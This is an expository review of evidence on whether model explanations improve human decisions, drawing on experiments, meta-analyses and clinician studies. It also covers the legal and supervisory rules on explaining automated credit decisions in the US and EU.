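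*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on what people do with a readable model. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. In the first three experiments, the model also used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

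In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow its advice any more closely, although they would have done better, on average, by accepting it. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

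The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people so much to read that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual. The results fit this explanation and also point to a simple remedy, since software can flag unusual cases whether or not the model is transparent.

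The participants were not estate agents and had nothing at stake beyond a small flat payment, so loan officers or doctors might behave differently. Still, the experiments are evidence against the assumption that a readable model will protect its users from its mistakes. A readable model can still help developers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's weights, which showed them where it would fail, and they note that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

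## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

The apartment-price experiments compared people who could see how a model worked with people who saw only its predictions. An organisation deciding whether to show explanations to its loan officers or doctors needs the same comparison, which measures what an explanation adds to the model's advice that staff will get either way.

Researchers often make an easier comparison, between people who have an explained model and people who have no model. A study of 35 neurosurgeons shows how much this can overstate the benefit of explanations. Each surgeon read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's predictions, and finally with both predictions and heatmaps. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps. The predictions added 5.2 percentage points, while the heatmaps added 0.8, or about seven of the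 875 readings, and the heatmaps' gain was not statistically significant.

These figures come from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies with clinicians. The review reports that the heatmaps made no significant difference, but it still counts this study among those in which explanations improved decisions, and it includes the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%.

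### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them. The table shows how the officer might respond with and without explanations.

| | Advice alone | Advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice when it is right | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Overrides the advice when it is wrong | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
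| Right decisions | 82 | 82 |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Here the explanations make both right and wrong advice more persuasive, so the officer accepts 16 wrong recommendations instead of 10. An experiment that measured only the total would still show no effect.

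The number of right decisions also depends on how accurate the model is. If the officer's habits stay the same and the model is right 95 times in 100, explanations raise the number of right decisions from 88 to about 94. If the model is right only 60 times, they lower it from 74 to below 67. Experimenters usually choose how often the model is wrong, and they often include many errors so that they can study how people respond to them. Two experiments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same explanations, even if people behave identically in both.

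Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found only 22 papers since 2018 whose experiments measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. Explanations and other interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven papers, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### What explanations add on average

The most useful summary of the evidence is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, participants chose between answers that were either right or wrong, and separate groups worked with and without explanations.

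Haag reports standardised differences. Each is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. People given a model's advice with an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76; about 4,600 participants). Compared with people given the advice alone, the gain was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16; about 7,700 participants), so nearly all of the benefit came from the advice.

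Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which depends partly on how the researchers assigned people to groups and how many participants they excluded afterwards. The experiments with the most problems reported the largest gains.

| Experiments comparing explanations with advice alone | Gain from explanations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | Yes |
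| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | Yes |
| Similar examples from the data | 0.07 | No |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | No |

Without the high-risk experiments, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. Haag was also fairly lenient, because an experiment could count as low-risk if its only fault was that the researchers had not published a plan in advance.

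The types of explanation did not differ significantly, so the table is not good evidence that attributions work better than counterfactuals. The result for counterfactuals also concerns people who make decisions, so it does not show whether a counterfactual helps a refused applicant who wants to know what to change.

Suppose that loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Explanations with an effect of 0.09 would then raise average accuracy by about 1.1 points. An officer who sees forty applications a day would make one more right decision every two or three days, or every four days with the low-risk estimate of 0.05. Reading the explanations, at 15 seconds each, would take ten minutes a day. That could be a good use of time for mortgages, where one mistake is expensive, but hardly for small purchases on credit.

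If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

The estimate has changed little as evidence has accumulated. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) drew on nine articles and found a gain of 0.07 over advice alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Haag used three times as many articles, which narrowed the interval but barely changed the average. Schemmer and colleagues also counted a display of the model's confidence as a kind of explanation, whereas Haag counted it as part of the advice.

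Both analyses leave out some possible benefits. They measure accuracy but not speed, and Haag excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after a task, to help them learn for the next one.

### When a person and a model work together

Advocates expect explanations to help a person and a model work better as a team. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to measure how well such teams perform. People with a model's help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If only the measured task mattered, leaving the work to the stronger of the two would have been better on average.

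Neither explanations nor displays of the model's confidence made a significant difference to these results, but the relative skill of the person and the model mattered a great deal. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The model was equally accurate on both.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
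| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people and models working together did better than either alone by 0.46 when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the model alone by 0.54 when the model was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. Someone who can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for deciding when the model is wrong.

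Explanations are meant to help people catch a model's mistakes, but people need their own knowledge of the task to do so. As models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks. An organisation may still want a person to decide for legal or ethical reasons, but it should not assume that an explanation will enable that person to correct the model.

Newer evidence on generative AI follows the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35.

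This time, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. The finding is encouraging but weak. Studies with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. People working alone are also the easier standard to beat. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

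### Why people follow wrong advice

When a model gives a wrong answer, its explanation is usually an argument for that answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how this affects people who judged beer and book reviews or answered questions from the LSAT law school exam. The models were about as accurate as the participants. Participants did better with the models' advice, but explanations did not improve their results beyond advice with a confidence score. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

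More persuasive advice can still raise accuracy if most of it is right. Schemmer and colleagues mention an experiment on diabetes care in which explanations also led people to follow wrong suggestions more readily. That experiment still showed the largest overall gain from explanations in their analysis.

Laziness is the obvious explanation for overreliance, but a person who follows advice without checking it may be making a sensible choice. Checking takes effort and most advice is right. Checking is worthwhile when

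c < p · q · v

where c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, and v is the cost of acting on it. If the advice is wrong one time in five, checking catches half of the mistakes and each mistake costs £50, then checking is worth up to £5 of the person's time. An explanation can reduce overreliance by making checking cheaper or more likely to succeed.

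Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In hard mazes, where checking the AI's answer unaided meant nearly solving the maze again, explanations that made the answer easier to check reduced overreliance. They made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer themselves. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less, and people relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more by being right. The result for hard mazes agrees with what DARPA's programme found about difficult tasks.

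A highlighted path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. Few explanations in use let people check the answer so easily. If a loan officer learns that high debt added 20 points to an applicant's predicted risk, the officer knows something about the model but still can't tell whether the applicant will repay. Reading the explanation takes time and doesn't make the prediction easier to check.

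Explanations may also change how people feel about the model. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the model's advice and could then change their answers. About half also saw SHAP values. The model was 98% accurate in tests, so the researchers altered some inputs to make it produce clear mistakes.

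People who saw explanations found the model more transparent. Those who found it more transparent tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with giving up a right answer for wrong advice. Among people with similar trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the model more transparent made this mistake less often, but this tendency was weaker than the harmful one linked to trust and responsibility. Overall, people who found the model more transparent followed more right advice and more wrong advice, to almost the same degree.

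The part about responsibility is plausible, since people think harder about a decision when they expect to have to justify it. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations and measured the attitudes with a questionnaire after the task. Someone who had followed the model throughout might well say then that the model was responsible.

### Explanations with feedback

In most of these experiments, participants never found out whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is why explanations look so poor. They reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis and recorded what chances participants had to learn. In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session with no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included groups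 that were told the right answers as they went along.

Feedback could help people use explanations to learn when a model tends to be wrong. A radiologist who learns the true diagnosis after each case might notice that the model is usually wrong when its heatmap highlights the edge of the image. Without feedback, the radiologist can judge only whether the heatmap looks sensible.

Berger and colleagues compared each combination of person and model with whichever of the two did better alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. When they had both, it did better by 0.30, but the interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. When people had no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

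This pattern doesn't show that feedback makes explanations work. None of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, and the studies being compared also differed in other ways. The positive estimate comes from 24 results in four papers. One of them, by Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations added nothing to advice with a confidence score. The good results that people and the model achieved together in that study may have more to do with the model's skill matching the participants'. The pattern kept its direction when Berger and colleagues allowed for the other factors in the original analysis, one at a time. They agree that only experiments that vary feedback can settle the question.

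Such experiments would be cheap to run, but good feedback is harder to arrange at work. A lender finds out whether an approved applicant repays only after months or years, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Loan officers could practise on old cases with known outcomes, though these would leave out refused applicants. Radiologists can get feedback more easily, because a biopsy or a later scan often shows the correct diagnosis. An organisation that wants explanations to improve decisions should probably plan the feedback at the same time.

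### Experiments with clinicians

Most participants in these experiments are members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Clinicians may know enough to use an explanation to catch a mistake, so results with them are especially relevant to routine use.

The most encouraging result comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists looked at 16 pictures of skin marks, half of which were melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI's explanations named the features behind its diagnosis in dermatologists' terms and showed where each one was in the picture. Average accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations, a gain of less than half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed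 the same.

All the dermatologists saw the same pictures twice, first with the diagnosis alone, so some of the gain could come from practice or from a second look. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors rarely remember medical images they have seen before, but the research they cite is about radiology. They could have avoided the problem by showing explanations first to half of the dermatologists. Haag excluded all experiments in which the same people worked under both conditions for this reason. The program alone scored 86.5% on the larger set of test pictures, so the dermatologists might have done even better by always following it.

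*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) used a sounder design. The researchers randomly assigned 31 medical geneticists to receive either predictions alone or predictions with heatmaps and scores for regions of the face. The geneticists tried to recognise inherited conditions in photographs of 18 children, first unaided and then with this help. The researchers chose the photographs so that about a third of the predictions were wrong.

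When the model's prediction was right, the share of correct diagnoses rose by 19 percentage points in the group shown only predictions and by 15 in the group also shown explanations. When the prediction was wrong, the share fell by 21 points in both groups. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. With 18 people in one group and 13 in the other, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but it found no sign that explanations protected these specialists from the model's mistakes.

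A much larger experiment had a similar result. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Unaided, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that gave too much weight to a patient's age. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. That difference was not significant, even though the heatmaps could have alerted clinicians to the bias. If clinicians who treat hospital patients can't use heatmaps to spot a biased model, a busy loan officer is unlikely to do better with a list of feature scores.

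More detailed explanations do not reliably improve decisions. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer diagnoses. The extra detail made the system harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy.

In the only real-time study in their review, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Participants in an experiment have little to do except consider the model's output, whereas a doctor in an emergency department also has to deal with the patient, the notes and a queue, and may give the model little attention, with or without an explanation.

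### Why the experiments disagree

Chance explains some of the disagreement. If the true effect is 0.09, an experiment needs about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Hardly any experiments are that large, and the median study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues had ten clinicians. The results of small experiments will scatter around the true value, and some will show large gains or losses by luck.

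Haag found weak evidence that chance and a few unusual studies account for much of the variation. Without the five results furthest from the average, the gain from explanations was still 0.10, but the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. The evidence is weak because removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

Whether an explanation helps people check an answer also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues compared visual puzzles with LSAT questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). On the puzzles, neither heatmaps nor written explanations significantly improved accuracy beyond the prediction alone. On the LSAT questions, people were right 48.5% of the time with predictions alone and 72.5% with explanations written by a language model. Readers can check a verbal argument for gaps step by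 step, which is harder to do with a description of a visual pattern. But the two experiments also used different AI models and had only 20 people in each group, so the task may not fully explain the difference in results.

Haag draws on a similar idea, cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task. On this view, counterfactuals might help someone explore how a model behaves but be useless to someone who has to classify cases quickly. The theory fits the finding that no type of explanation is clearly best. It is also hard to refute, because after any disappointing result a researcher can say that the explanation didn't fit the task. To be useful to an organisation, the theory would have to predict which explanations will work.

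### Trust without accuracy

Developers often offer explanations to win users' trust, and explainability does correlate with trust, but only weakly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

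A stronger link would not necessarily be good, because trust can rise without accuracy rising too. The first experiment by Cohen and colleagues separates the two. Its 27 participants answered each visual puzzle three times: unaided, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer.

| | Unaided | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
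| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence slightly without improving their accuracy. An organisation that judged explanations by asking its staff how sure they felt would therefore have wrongly concluded that the explanation was the useful part.

Explanations can also help people adjust their confidence appropriately. The geneticists' confidence rose more with explanations than without them when the prediction was right, and fell more when it was wrong. They seem to have sensed a problem with the wrong predictions, but this did not lead to better diagnoses.

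Clinicians like explanations, as the doctors in the MYCIN team's survey expected to. Ud Din and colleagues found 33 studies that directly measured trust or confidence, and it rose in 24 of them. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, and the other two found mixed results or no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases that researchers had deliberately made it get wrong.

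In both successful studies, the explanations were designed to prevent overreliance. One study slowed clinicians down, and the other gave them contrasting explanations to weigh. Most medical imaging software in the review instead showed a heatmap supporting a single answer.

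## What does the law require, and do explanations help those who enforce it?

A lender may have to explain its refusals even if explanations don't help its loan officers. Legislators intended the explanations for applicants, who may want to correct a mistake or contest the decision, and for the authorities that check whether the lender obeys the law.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

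The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to race and other grounds, and added a requirement, still in force, that lenders give reasons when they refuse credit. Supporters expected lenders who had to explain their decisions to discriminate less. They also wanted applicants to learn where their credit was weak and to spot errors in their records.

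Regulation B normally gives a lender 30 days to answer a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low, or that they did not meet the lender's internal standards, is not enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

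This comes close to routine explanation, because the lender must give reasons for every refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision and whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. But the reasons need little detail. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short, and it doesn't have to say what would have led to approval.

Many scoring systems award points for each factor. For these, the commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. The lender in this invented example states two reasons.

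| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 (15 short) | 45 (25 short) |
| Debt | 25 | 45 (20 short) | 40 (15 short) |
| Payment record | 30 | 40 (10 short) | 50 (20 short) |

Under the first method, the notice cites debt and income. Under the second, it cites income and payment record but not debt. Both notices would comply, so lenders had some choice of baseline long before SHAP existed.

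An opaque model does not assign separate points to each feature, but a lender can compute each feature's attribution and report the features with the largest ones in words an applicant will recognise. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP and feature importance were the most widely used explanation methods in a 2024 survey of British financial firms.

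The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees much of consumer lending, issued two circulars about such models. In the first, from 2022, it told lenders that they could not excuse a breach by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for some models. In effect, lenders could not use a model if they could not accurately explain its refusals.

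The second circular, from 2023, dealt with vague reasons. Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders were ticking whichever was closest to the real one. The bureau said lenders had to state the real reason even if it was not on the list. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

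The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, which still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. They were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew together, mainly because its new policy was to avoid issuing guidance. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer law centre NCLC, points out that the bureau did not question the content of any of them in its withdrawal notice. Mondaq's *CFPB rescinds 67 guidance documents* reports that the bureau may reissue some, but only where guidance is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. A circular that makes opaque models harder to use seems unlikely to meet those conditions.

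The Act and Regulation B remain in force, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. A lender that sends unfaithful attributions risks breaking the law. But applicants can no longer cite the bureau's statement that a complicated model is no excuse, and a court would have to reach that conclusion itself.

### The dispute over a European right to explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions of all kinds, not only those about credit. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a program makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can give their point of view, contest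 the decision, and demand that a human step in.

Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and is not binding in the way the articles are.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the new regulation would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that the drafters had put the explanation in the recital and left it out of Article 22. Article 15 also uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which require companies to provide information when they collect the data, before making any decision. At that stage, a company can explain how its system works in general but not why it refused a particular person. Wachter, Mittelstadt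 and Floridi concluded that Article 15 required only the general description.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed later that year. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and specific explanations differ so much, since someone who knows enough about how a system works can often tell why it gave a particular result. The invented loan formula is an extreme case, because anyone who has it can explain every refusal.

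It was still unsettled what the law required when Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) reviewed the question in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. European data protection authorities had issued guidance asking companies to find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision, but it was quite unclear what would be enough. Bordt and colleagues expected the EU's highest court would have to decide.

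### A refused phone contract

It did so in a case about a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company appealed, claiming that the information was a trade secret.

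In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. The company had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, but this did not let her understand how it had reached the score. CK received no further information after the ruling, because the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already told her enough.

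CK took the city to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert said that the company should hand over the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different answers counted the same. The expert also said that the company should supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received said that her credit standing was very good.

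The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what Article 15 required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, much as Selbst and Powles had, and said that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

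The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the person must be able to understand from it which of their data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard. The company must give an explanation even when the process is complex. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

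This last suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation, but a single counterfactual would not be enough because it leaves out other data the company used. The invented lender would do better to say how much the applicant's risk would fall without each of the three factors. Shapley values would be worse because they do not measure the effect of changing one factor.

The Court also ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake.

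The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if CK can verify it herself. The Court of Justice gave her less than that. It told the company to explain why its real assessment differed from the result it had reported to her, but it did not give her a general right to the formula or to other people's scores. She must therefore rely on an authority or a court to compare the explanation with the model.

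The right also covers only decisions that a program makes alone. The Court had already read this condition broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. An applicant whose loan officer gives the score only modest weight may still have no right under Article 15(1)(h).

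Time is a further obstacle, since few people would spend years on a dispute over a €10 contract. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment, which the court in Vienna then still had to apply.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a second right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, including those a person makes with the system's help. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

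Annex III of the Act lists most of the relevant high-risk uses. Assessing people's creditworthiness is one of them, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Article 86 could therefore help an applicant whose loan officer merely consults a score.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not change Article 86. The new timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not list Article 86 among its exceptions, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act.

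It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the EU postponed both the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties that follow. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A lender can argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant can reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The amendment does not settle the point, but the lender probably has the better argument, because the classification rules also determine which of the listed systems pose too little risk to count as high-risk.

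Under the amended Article 111, the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already in use when the new dates arrive only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that installed a credit model in November 2027 and made no significant changes to its design might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

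The three duties differ a good deal:

| | US credit law | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Refusals of credit, by a person or a program | Significant decisions by a program alone | Significant decisions that rely on a high-risk system, even if a person decides |
| What the person can learn | The specific, principal reasons | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
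| Position in late 2026 | In force, without the CFPB's guidance on complex models | In force, with the Court's 2025 interpretation | Formally in force, but perhaps of no use until December 2027 |

### What bank supervisors want

Bank supervisors have reason to ask for explanations because they need to know whether a model underestimates risks or discriminates, and whether the bank's managers understand it. *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reviews guidelines on models from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple mentioned explainability by name, but all required banks to document and validate their models. Many also expected senior managers to understand and challenge the models, which is difficult when a model is opaque.

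Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that these guidelines treat complexity as a source of risk and place heavier demands on riskier models, so they call most strongly for explanations of the models that are hardest to explain.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that explanations can change drastically after a small change to the input, and that there is no accepted measure of whether they are correct. They recommend that banks use several explanation methods for a complex model. That may help a supervisor notice a problem, but the methods often disagree, and then somebody has to decide which one to believe.

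Their boldest proposal is to let banks use some models that fall slightly short of the standard for explanation, provided they perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, continuous monitoring, human oversight and automatic halts in extreme conditions. Most of these safeguards check what the model does, so they work even if no one can explain its behaviour.

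The proposal for bank capital goes further. Capital is the cushion that a bank must hold against losses, and a bank that calculates its own risks has an interest in a low estimate. International rules therefore set a floor. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at €100 billion, the bank must use a figure of at least €72.5 billion, even if its own models produce a lower one. Supervisors can enforce a floor without understanding the model, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter one for complex AI models, or allowing such models only for certain kinds of risk.

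Models from outside suppliers are a particular problem. In the British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. For such models, American guidelines from 2011 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. The guidelines from the United Arab Emirates are stricter and treat an outside model as unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it.

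Supervisors would also need training to use what banks send them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that supervisors' staff may find even readable models difficult, and explanations of opaque models more so.

In a 2022 study, the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on models of consumer credit. Some tools reliably identified the features behind a refusal, but no tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how people used them. Removing the features that the tools linked to a gap between demographic groups was not a good way to close the gap, and automated searches for a fairer model worked better. These findings give some support for using such tools to write credit notices, provided that somebody checks the particular tool on the particular model, and weaker support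 for using them to deal with discrimination.

### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt and colleagues think that the law often relies on explanations in the wrong situations. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a lender explaining why it refused a loan. The team wants the most accurate explanation it can get, whereas the lender expects the applicant to use the explanation against it and so has an interest in giving one that leaves nothing to contest. But an explanation helps the applicant contest the decision or do better next time only if it is true.

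Bordt and colleagues argue that there is generally no single true reason for a complicated model's output, only various reasonable ways to summarise what the model did. In one example, they used four methods to explain one model's prediction. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. Without lying, a lender can choose the method, and often the people it compares the applicant with, and can defend either choice if anyone objects. Researchers have also shown that organisations can deliberately manipulate explanations.

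This argument is stronger than the usual complaint that explanations are imperfect. Better methods would not remove the lender's choice of explanation, and penalties for false statements would not remove it either, because every available explanation may be accurate by its own standard. The argument also exposes a weakness in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which requires a company to explain what it "actually applied". Several quite different explanations of a complex model could meet that requirement.

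The argument applies less well to supervisors than to applicants. Bordt and colleagues observe that people come to trust an expert whose explanations repeatedly prove right, which gives the expert a reason to be honest. A refused applicant usually gets one letter, so the lender has little to lose by making it unhelpful. But a bank deals with its supervisor for decades, and the supervisor can inspect its records and punish it.

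Authorities can also remove some of the choice by prescribing the method and the comparison group in advance, as the commentary on Regulation B partly does. This would make notices from different lenders comparable but not complete, and lenders would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an authority unwilling to leave any discretion to the owner of an opaque model must forbid such models and require transparent or otherwise constrained ones. Rudin argues for the same position on different grounds for high-stakes decisions.

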